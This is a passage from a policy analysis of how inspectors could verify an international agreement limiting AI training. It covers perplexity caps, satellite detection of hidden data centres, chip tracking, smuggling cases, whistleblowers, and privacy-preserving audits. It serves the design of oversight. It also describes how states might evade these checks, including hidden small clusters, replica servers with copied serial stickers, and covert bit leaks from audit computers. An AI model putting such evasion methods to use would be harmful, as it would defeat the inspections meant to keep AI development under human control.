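A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data. He proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* endorsed the broader idea of limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people.

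OpenAI also published measurements for 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If better algorithms explain much of this, a threshold set in FLOP is quickly becoming outdated. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity to compute because perplexity also improves when a model is trained more efficiently.

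Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, a rival developer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using this measure as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. As Lorica summarises the reply, a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

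In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress outside pretraining matters. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best such models (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would carry over exactly, particularly if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

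Comparing companies is also difficult. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a limit than they are. Measuring per character would solve this, but the companies would still need a common test text. OpenAI took its text from its own private code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors.

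*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges the problems of comparison and of progress outside pretraining. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to translate into specific risks and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think a limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways to slow AI development. They add that a company could stay within the limit by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, because such a model would predict ordinary text badly.

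Pachocki's proposal is for companies that choose to cooperate, and applying it to a state that conceals its work would raise further problems. To measure perplexity, inspectors need the model itself, or at least the probabilities it assigns, and they must know that the developer has not submitted a worse version. They also cannot know the final score until the run ends, whereas they can add up compute as it proceeds. Under the reference agreement, perplexity would therefore work better as one of the tests of a finished model (subgoal 1B) than as a replacement for the compute threshold.

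## Finding undeclared data centres: satellites, supplier records and insiders

The checks at declared data centres work only if inspectors know where the chips are. A state could evade them by training a model on undeclared chips in a building that inspectors have no reason to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect agreements to fail first at finding these hidden chips. They argue that as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, controlling known chips gets more expensive, but finding hidden ones eventually becomes impossible because a small data centre looks like any other building.

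### What satellite images can reveal

Al Hakam escaped the bombing of 1991 because it looked harmless. A large data centre is harder to mistake for something else. Its chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs a lot of cooling equipment, and it often has substations and rows of backup generators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts can pick out these features in commercial satellite images with 50-centimetre resolution.

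The signs fade quickly as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| Site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000 H100-equivalents** | 10 megawatts (MW) | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

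The largest of these sites fits into about 2,000 square metres, and the smallest into a 12-metre shipping container. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a group of towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres would stand out.

Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night. But so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need the records of the state's own power companies, and the state could run a hidden site on off-grid generators.

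Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could detect most sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and far fewer of the smaller ones, if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try to hide its sites, they cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

The 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published software that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be anywhere in that range.

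Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. Suppose a country has 500,000 large buildings and five hidden data centres. Software that recognises all five but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings would flag about 5,000 buildings in total. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, even those that use 50 to 100 MW or more. Epoch AI, a research group that maps large data centres from images and permits, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it expects to miss some obscure sites, and warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute. Intelligence agencies may do better because they have better images and other sources, but no public evidence shows that anyone can reliably search a country for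 unknown sites of 10 MW.

Images are more useful once analysts have a site to examine. In April 2025 a company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The same spring, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre in Memphis owned by the AI company xAI, which had been offered permits for 15. Analysts can also use archived images of a building's construction to estimate from the foundations how many rows of equipment it was meant to hold. An inspected state cannot destroy these archives the way Iraq destroyed its documents. But it could put its chips in an existing building or in a hidden room at a declared data centre.

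### What a hidden site could train

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents that runs at 40 per cent of its peak rate performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

How much undeclared data centres matter depends on the agreement's compute threshold. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a threshold. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and ban them above 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25. Aguirre's proposal and a separate one by Miotti and colleagues would both require a licence from 10^25 and ban runs above 10^27.

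| Size of run (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents | Time on 100,000 | Rule at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^22** | 42 minutes | 4 minutes | Monitoring (Scher) |
| **10^24** | 2.9 days | 7 hours | Ban (Scher) |
| **10^25** | 29 days | 2.9 days | Ban (Al Ramiah), licence (Aguirre, Miotti) |
| **10^27** | 7.9 years | 289 days | Ban (Aguirre, Miotti) |

A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is therefore a minor threat to a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, because reaching that threshold would take almost eight years. The same site could break a ban at 10^24 FLOP in three days. If the reference agreement set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the site could complete an undeclared run every month. A site ten times as large, which Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out, could break even the 10^27 ban within ten months.

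Some of the proposals also regulate clusters by size, whatever they are running. Aguirre would require a licence for clusters with a peak of at least 10^18 FLOP per second, or 1,000 H100-equivalents. Miotti and colleagues would require one from 100 H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters from 16 H100s. No satellite could find hidden clusters that small.

The 10 MW limit also becomes less reassuring as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that computation per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Over four years, the increase would be 1.6^4 ≈ 6.6, so a site that once had enough power for 10,000 H100s could run newer chips equivalent to about 65,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak rate, those chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than five days and 10^27 in less than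 15 months. If an agreement describes the detection limit in H100-equivalents, its parties would need to revise the figure regularly.

A state could also divide training between several sites. Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and twenty of them would equal one site with 100,000 H100s. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but they think a state would accept a penalty of, for example, 30 per cent. If training took 30 per cent longer, the twenty clusters would need about 376 days to reach 10^27 FLOP.

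However, every additional site gives inspectors another chance. If they had a 10 per cent chance of discovering each cluster, independently of the others, their chance of finding at least one of the twenty would be

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

If each cluster has a 2 per cent chance of being found, this falls to 0.33. Dividing the work therefore helps a cheater only if small sites are much harder to find than large ones, and the evidence from cooling equipment suggests that they are.

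### Tracing chips to their owners

Because buildings are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards. UNSCOM similarly compared deliveries of growth media with what was left in storage. Chip records should be easier to collect, since making AI chips depends on fewer than 20 factories worldwide.

Public data already cover a large part of the market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates sales from chip companies' revenues, then assigns the chips to buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and news reports. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million untraced.

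These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide.

The untraced remainder is 22 per cent of the total, half the share of growth media that was missing in Iraq. But a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only 0.05 per cent of the world's supply. Even if the remainder shrank to one million H100-equivalents, it could fill 100 such sites. A small percentage gap can therefore hide an entire training run, as it can inside a declared data centre.

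Inspectors could improve on Epoch AI's estimates if manufacturers had to give them serial numbers and delivery records. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies held 71 per cent of total AI computing power at the end of 2025, so audits of those five would cover most of it. Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them, however. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 per cent of them to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

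If inspectors could track every new chip, they would only have to search for chips that a state had hidden before the agreement began. That stock would slowly become less useful, because old chips use more electricity for the same work and the state could not easily replace them. But better algorithms would let the same chips train more capable models.

### Smuggling and false papers

American export controls on AI chips test how well governments can track the chips. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a method that recurs in the prosecutions. A front company buys chips legally from an American supplier, the paperwork names a customer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the chips on to China. Prosecutors have charged eleven people, and two have pleaded guilty. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000,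 $974 million would buy about 24,000 chips, more than enough for a data centre at the limit of detection. The $974 million covers only the schemes that investigators discovered.

Epoch AI does not include smuggled chips in its figures for China, so it probably counts them under whoever bought them on paper. Leasing can also make ownership records misleading, because the recorded owner stays the same while somebody else decides what the chip does. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation which found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips and leased or sold some to companies in Southeast Asia.

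Visits can fail too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors say the group had already shipped servers to China when inspectors came to check the servers. They say it displayed non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who only reads labels would count such replicas as real, so inspectors need to switch the machines on.

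Some of the people accused worked for the suppliers. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and called an Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). In November, fifteen security and AI policy experts asked the US Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips, as *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports. Their letter does not prove that Nvidia did so, but it points to a weakness of supplier records. A company that profits from a sale has little reason to ask where the goods will end up.

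*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests two checks that do not depend on paperwork. Inspectors could ask an owner to send back a particular chip at short notice, which would expose a replica. They could also measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most

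200,000 × 0.005 / 2 = 500 km away.

This could show that a chip has left the country, but not which building it is in, and it gives no information about a chip that is switched off in a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart add that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place.

Under the reference agreement, the cheater might be a government rather than a smuggler hiding from one, and it could tell its customs officers and companies to confirm false records. The most valuable records would therefore be those held in other countries, as in the Iraqi case. Records from Taiwan's chip factories could provide such a check on the United States, whose own companies design and buy most of the chips.

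### Chips from China's own factories

Foreign suppliers' records are less useful for goods that a country makes itself. If Iraq had made enough growth media at home, it could have grown bacteria without leaving a trace in those records. China already produces AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, which Epoch AI counts in its Chinese total. As Chinese production grows, sales records from Nvidia and Taiwan will cover a smaller share of China's chips.

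The comparison is limited because Iraq could make growth media with simple means, while an advanced chip factory is enormous and depends on rare equipment. A hidden factory is therefore less likely than a known one that makes more chips than it reports. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors visit chip factories and check whether output matches the declared capacity.

That comparison would have to be precise, because many chips fail their tests and the share that works varies. Suppose a factory starts work on a million AI chips in a year and reports that 60 per cent are usable. If the true figure is 63 per cent, it has 30,000 chips that do not appear in any record. Inspectors would also need to count the rejected chips and watch the factory destroy them. They could get a second count from memory, as long as China's chips use high-bandwidth memory from the three foreign companies that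 make it.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory whose output inspectors cannot track. That might work technically, but China would be giving up an industry it built partly to escape foreign control, and would probably demand equally strict monitoring of the factories that supply the United States.

### Insiders where speaking out is dangerous

People who work on a hidden project can reveal what neither images nor sales records show. Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek did this for the Soviet programme, and Hussein Kamel's defection led Iraq to admit much more than it had before. But it can take years before somebody speaks. Pasechnik defected 18 years after the secret decree that started the modern Soviet programme. Smithson writes that scientists who objected to the work had nowhere to turn, because censors controlled the press and the KGB spied on the staff. Insiders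 also risk retaliation, and Kamel was killed after he returned to Iraq in February 1996.

The best data on whistleblowers come from much safer places. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020, 73 per cent of them in the United States. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were employees, and at least 87 per cent acted partly for moral reasons. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and 13 per cent received death threats. All 30 succeeded in exposing something, so the sample is weak evidence of how many people stayed silent or went unheard, and it is even weaker evidence for a country where the penalty might be prison or execution.

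A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 200 people know about a hidden data centre and that each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

If fear reduces each person's chance of leaking to 0.01 per cent, the chance of any leak falls to about 2 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, since one arrest can silence a whole team, but the example shows why a large staff does not guarantee a leak. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed about 65,000 people.

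Most proposed schemes are meant to reduce the danger to whistleblowers or increase their reward. Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, legal protection, visas and a share of any fine, as American financial regulators already offer. Scher and Thiergart discuss asylum and communication channels safe from surveillance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would extend asylum to a whistleblower's family, which matters because a government can punish relatives who stay behind.

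Few governments would welcome such an offer to their own citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rewards could look like paying people to defect. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower schemes to work best when the inspected state cooperates, for example by telling employees how to report a violation and promising not to punish them. A state with something to hide might make that promise and break it. Foreign intelligence services can recruit sources without the state's permission, but the other side would have to decide whether to trust what they report.

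Employees also might not see a hidden training run as wrong. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers because they think states would accept an agreement as strict as theirs only if many people were worried about AI. The reference agreement is milder because it requires disclosure but bans nothing. An engineer might regard a secret run as ordinary national defence. Soviet officials encouraged a similar view by telling some scientists that their research was only a defence against American biological weapons.

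People at a data centre, though, would find it easier than those scientists to recognise a violation. New recruits to the Soviet programme might suspect that their research was for weapons, but officials confirmed this only to those they let further into the secret. Under the reference agreement, the purpose of a training run does not matter, so a technician who installs cooling equipment or replaces broken servers would need to know only that the building holds thousands of AI chips and is not on the list of declared sites. The two governments may not want to publish that list, but the secretariat could check an address against it for anyone who asked.

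Even a willing insider may report a site too late. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least two-thirds of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. Insiders are therefore more likely to expose a site that a state keeps using than to stop its first run.

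Rewards and asylum would also attract people with invented stories. Curveball was seeking asylum when he described mobile weapons factories that did not exist, and inspectors had no fixed place to look for them. A report of a hidden data centre would usually be easier to test, because thousands of chips need a building with power and cooling, and moving them takes time. Analysts could compare the address with archived images and electricity records within days. To confirm the report, inspectors would still have to get inside before the state could remove the chips.

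## Protecting secrets: inspecting AI developers without copying their work

To check a declared training run, or a tip about a hidden one, inspectors need access to buildings that hold secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol partly because it feared that visits would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories. An AI developer has even more to lose from a careless inspection. But computers could do much of the inspecting, and engineers can limit what a computer passes on in a way they can't limit what a human visitor remembers.

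### What an inspector could learn

| Secret | Checks that could expose it | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Reruns of training, tests of the finished model | The model itself |
| **Training methods** | Reruns, network recordings, interviews with staff | Better models from the same compute |
| **Chip capacity** | Declarations, chip counts, power sensors | An estimate of how fast the country can expand its AI work |
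| **Military and intelligence work** | Any detailed record of what the chips did | Knowledge of which sites matter most in a conflict |

Losing a model's weights would be worse than losing a factory process. Somebody who copies the weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a visitor who memorises the layout of a vaccine plant still has to build a plant and get it to work. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable disk. The owner may never notice the theft, because it still has the original. Stolen weights probably lose their value faster than a good factory process, because better models soon appear, but this would do little to reassure a government that fears what a rival could do with them this year.

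The reference agreement does not require inspectors to have the weights. But the most direct check, repeating part of the training, works only if some computer loads the weights, the training data and the code. The technical problem is to let a computer use all this without letting the inspecting side copy any of it.

No technical method can keep chip capacity secret, because the agreement would require developers to declare the chips used in each large training run.

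### Committing to data with a hash

The first protection is the hash, which lets a developer commit to a record without showing it to anyone. Suppose a developer gives the inspectors only the hash of a log entry that reads "Run 7: 20,000 chips, 30 days". If somebody later changes 30 days to 20, the entry will no longer match the hash.

Such a short entry also needs protection against guessing. With 100,000 possible chip numbers and 365 possible durations, there are only 36.5 million combinations, and a laptop could hash them all within minutes to find the one that matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it and keeping that number secret until the check.

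A hash shows only that a record has not changed since the developer committed to it. A log that was false from the start will also have a valid hash, so a person or a program still has to examine the data.

### Running the check on a machine both sides trust

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that many such examinations can already run on confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that hides data from the machine's operator while the chip works on it. Both sides first read the program's code. Each then supplies its private data, and both see only the result. For example, a developer could supply a model, a government institute could supply 500 test questions, and the program would release only the score. The questions need protection too, because a test about biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer who knew the questions could train the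 model to pass.

The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of exchange. Harack thinks the approach is ready for wide use with commercial models, but would not trust it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also expresses doubt that confidential computing would be secure against every state.

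*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by MIRI researcher Cankaya, starts from the worst case, in which each government works with its own companies to cheat or steal. Cankaya doubts that two such rivals could ever trust the same advanced chip. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

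Cankaya's answer is to use several computers, each trusted by at least one party. An audit room inside the data centre would hold three of them, with different hardware and software. The developer's side would trust one, the inspecting side another and a third party the last. To check five minutes of a training run:

1. The inspectors choose the hashes for those five minutes and send them in through an optical fibre that carries signals only one way.
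2. The developer supplies the data behind the hashes.
3. Each computer confirms that the data fit the hashes, then repeats the calculation.
4. If all three get the same result, the room releases a short answer such as "match", and the developer sees exactly what the inspectors see.

The weights never leave the building, even when encrypted. Harack prefers a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. There would be fewer rooms to guard, but developers would have to send the centre their most valuable files.

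The audit room has a precedent in nuclear inspections. A device called CIVET analyses radiation measurements that could reveal a warhead's design, but gives inspectors only a pass or a fail. But according to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Repeating part of a training run requires far more complicated chips. Using three computers avoids the need for a single trusted chip, but nobody has yet built a complete audit room.

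The three computers must also get identical results, which is difficult because chips differ in how they round numbers. Cankaya has shown that software can reproduce another chip's rounding exactly for a model with 4 billion weights, but the leading models are far larger.

### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof would make the audit room unnecessary. It is a way to convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be

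(1/2)^20 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. Ben ends up convinced that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

In the same way, a developer could prove that a particular model produced a particular output without showing anyone the weights. The proof takes much more computation than the work it proves. Cankaya cites an early system that needed about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with 81 million weights. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. The chip could do the processing itself in about half a second, so the proof took well over a thousand times as long.

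Sampling makes that cost more bearable. At 803 seconds each, the 3,200 random checks that would probably expose a false-record rate of 0.1 per cent would take

3,200 × 803 ≈ 2.6 million seconds,

or 30 days on one A100 and about seven hours on a hundred.

These experiments tested models that were answering queries, and proofs of training would be harder. The systems hide the weights but require the developer to publish the model's architecture, which may also be a trade secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture too, but only for convolutional networks, an older design used mostly for images. A proof about declared work also cannot show that the chips did nothing else.

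### Limiting what can leave the site

The last protection assumes that some data will leak and limits how much. The weights in the earlier example take up 8 × 10^12 bits. An ordinary 100-gigabit data centre link could carry them away in 80 seconds. If all the hidden routes out of the building together carried only 1,000 bits per second, the theft would take

8 × 10^12 / 1,000 = 8 × 10^9 seconds,

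or about 250 years.

The same limit does much less to protect smaller secrets. A 100-kilobyte description of a training method would leak in 13 minutes, and the answer to "Is this site doing military work?" takes a single bit. Cankaya thinks a whole data centre could realistically keep hidden leaks below a few thousand bits per second, but not stop them entirely. In the audit room, however, a computer built by the inspecting side holds the developer's secrets, so even a few bits could matter.

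The inspecting side's computer could leak information by deliberately giving a wrong answer, and this leak is hard to close. The room would then release nothing, which would give the inspectors outside one bit of information. Twenty such bits could single out one possibility among about a million (2^20). The two governments would therefore have to agree on how many failures to tolerate before investigating.

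The information in honest answers also accumulates. An inspector who may ask any 20 yes-or-no questions can learn as much as a spy who smuggles out 20 bits, so an agreement has to restrict the questions as well as the answers.

### How much has been tested

| Method | Demonstrated so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Recording and hashing traffic** | Frankfurt's stock exchange records its network traffic with 60 devices | A recorder that two rival states both accept |
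| **Confidential computing** | Chips are on sale, and three organisations have exchanged private data | Evidence that it withstands a great power |
| **Audit room with three computers** | Simpler devices for nuclear warheads | A complete working room |
| **Zero-knowledge proofs** | A model with 13 billion weights answering queries | Proofs of training for the largest models |
| **Limits on outgoing data** | A modified network switch that removes hidden messages from traffic | A version for a whole data centre, tested against expert attackers |

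Most of the parts therefore exist, but nobody has shown that they would work together against an intelligence service with years to prepare. An attacker could also practise on a replica before attacking the real system. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely about a related idea, building verification into the chips. The most optimistic expected mass production within two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

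### Daley's feedback argument

Daley argues that even good technology might not produce an agreement, because the problems of verification make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The other side is then less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement there use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the first state's fear of spying.

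Better analysis can expose secrets sooner. Analysts can learn more from harmless-looking reports by combining them with satellite images and job advertisements. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival could extract from stored reports using the AI systems available in five years.

Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a very large cavity, but how much this would help a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that favoured the cheater and insisted that any remaining risk was too great. Supporters emphasised how hard the method would be to carry out. Daley expects similar arguments about compute, in which critics treat every imaginable way to hide a training run as proof that nobody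 can verify the agreement.

The history of the BWC supports much of this. American negotiators restricted what visitors could see, and their government then complained that the protocol would miss violators. But the United States never took the last step of asking for more access to settle its doubts. It concluded that no amount of access would be enough, and the talks stopped.

Events in Iraq between 1996 and 1998 came closer to the full cycle. Iraq kept inspectors out of sensitive sites and complained of spying. The inspectors became more suspicious and began recording the radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's guards, which gave Iraq a better reason to complain. Iraq had also deceived the inspectors for years, so fear of spying was only part of the cause of the conflict.

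Some evidence also goes against the argument. Other governments with large drug industries and biodefence programmes faced the same risks as the United States but were willing to accept the draft protocol. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty were already visiting American companies without exposing their secrets. Governments can therefore avoid the cycle, particularly once they have some experience of successful inspections.

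### Would privacy-preserving checks remove the trade-off?

Harack is more hopeful. If the United States and China could check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets, more transparency would no longer mean less security, and Daley's cycle would not start. Harack's best argument is that both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it keeps nothing beyond the agreed answer, while no one can guarantee the same of a human inspector.

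This is largely convincing in principle for weights and training methods, and it gives AI an advantage over biology, where a visitor has to walk through the factory to check it. If the equipment works as designed, the commercial half of the objection that hurt the draft protocol should therefore be easier to answer for AI.

Military secrets are harder to protect. A rival learns from the declarations how many chips a country can devote to a single training run, and a pattern of honest answers may show which sites do secret work. Exempting military data centres would protect them but give a cheating country an obvious place to hide violations, as the exemptions for biodefence would have done. Even with zero-knowledge proofs, governments would still have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

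Daley proposes to slow the cycle rather than end it. Daley says monitoring should have "filterability", meaning that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else, and that the inspected side can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six small verification tasks. Daley considers it still conjecture whether this is possible for large AI data centres against a hostile state.

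Daley also wants the two countries to test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, and the treaty later adopted many of their methods, but their work took two decades. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially.

### What companies would accept, then and now

American drug companies opposed intrusive international inspections through most of the BWC talks, and their trade associations avoided taking a public position on the final draft. The leading AI companies have been much more welcoming to outsiders, at least those from their own country or its allies.

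In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. By November such evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and Amodei suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American legislation should cover both embedded evaluators and audits.

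Other companies have promised less than Anthropic. In September, five of them joined it in signing a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

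A company that chooses its own auditor may choose a lenient one. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies. Not everyone trusts the company's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for the November proposals outside Anthropic.

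AI companies might still refuse inspectors from a rival country. In 2001, drug companies were used to thousands of visits a year from the US Food and Drug Administration but still objected to international inspections. A company can sue an American auditor who leaks its secrets, and the US government has good reason to help keep those secrets from China. The government would have much less power over a Chinese inspector who took them home. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, but also to keep its export controls and prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

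Domestic audits could still provide the sort of published test that the American side lacked in the BWC talks. If the new auditors publish what access they needed and whether anything leaked, future negotiators will at least know what a thorough check of an AI developer involves. A company could test whether a foreign inspection would be safe by installing an audit room in one of its data centres and inviting experts with an intelligence agency's skills to try to steal a dummy model from it.

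## Consent, enforcement and time: what inspectors of AI would lack

Audit rooms and hashes could make inspections safer for the inspected country, but they cannot make a government admit inspectors or act on their findings. UNSCOM could rely on outside pressure in Iraq, but inspectors of AI training in the United States and China would depend mostly on consent and have far less time.

### What UNSCOM had behind it

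Iraq had just lost a war when the Security Council gave it a binding order to disarm. Sanctions on its oil gave it a reason to cooperate, and inspectors could go anywhere at any time. UNMOVIC considered such powers "unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections".

Even these powers were not enough. UNMOVIC's first lesson is that the permanent members of the Security Council have to stay united, because Iraq exploited their disagreements. The mandate let inspectors go anywhere but also mentioned Iraq's rights and sovereignty, which helped Iraq contest visits to sensitive sites. UNMOVIC therefore recommends making a mandate as specific as possible and adjusting it when circumstances change.

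UNMOVIC preferred inspections to begin in a cooperative atmosphere, as in South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors. Syria shows how much cooperation can matter. It declared its chemical weapons in 2013 under Bashar al-Assad, who lost power in December 2024. In May 2026, after a search that the new authorities supported, inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared chemical weapons there, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

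| What UNSCOM had | Closest substitute between the United States and China |
|---|---|
| **A defeated state** | Reciprocity: each country admits inspectors because the other does |
| **A binding Council order** | A treaty, since both countries can veto Council action |
| **Oil sanctions** | Control of chips, rare earths and market access |
| **Access anywhere at any time** | Managed access |
| **Money from the inspected state** | Contributions that either country can withhold |

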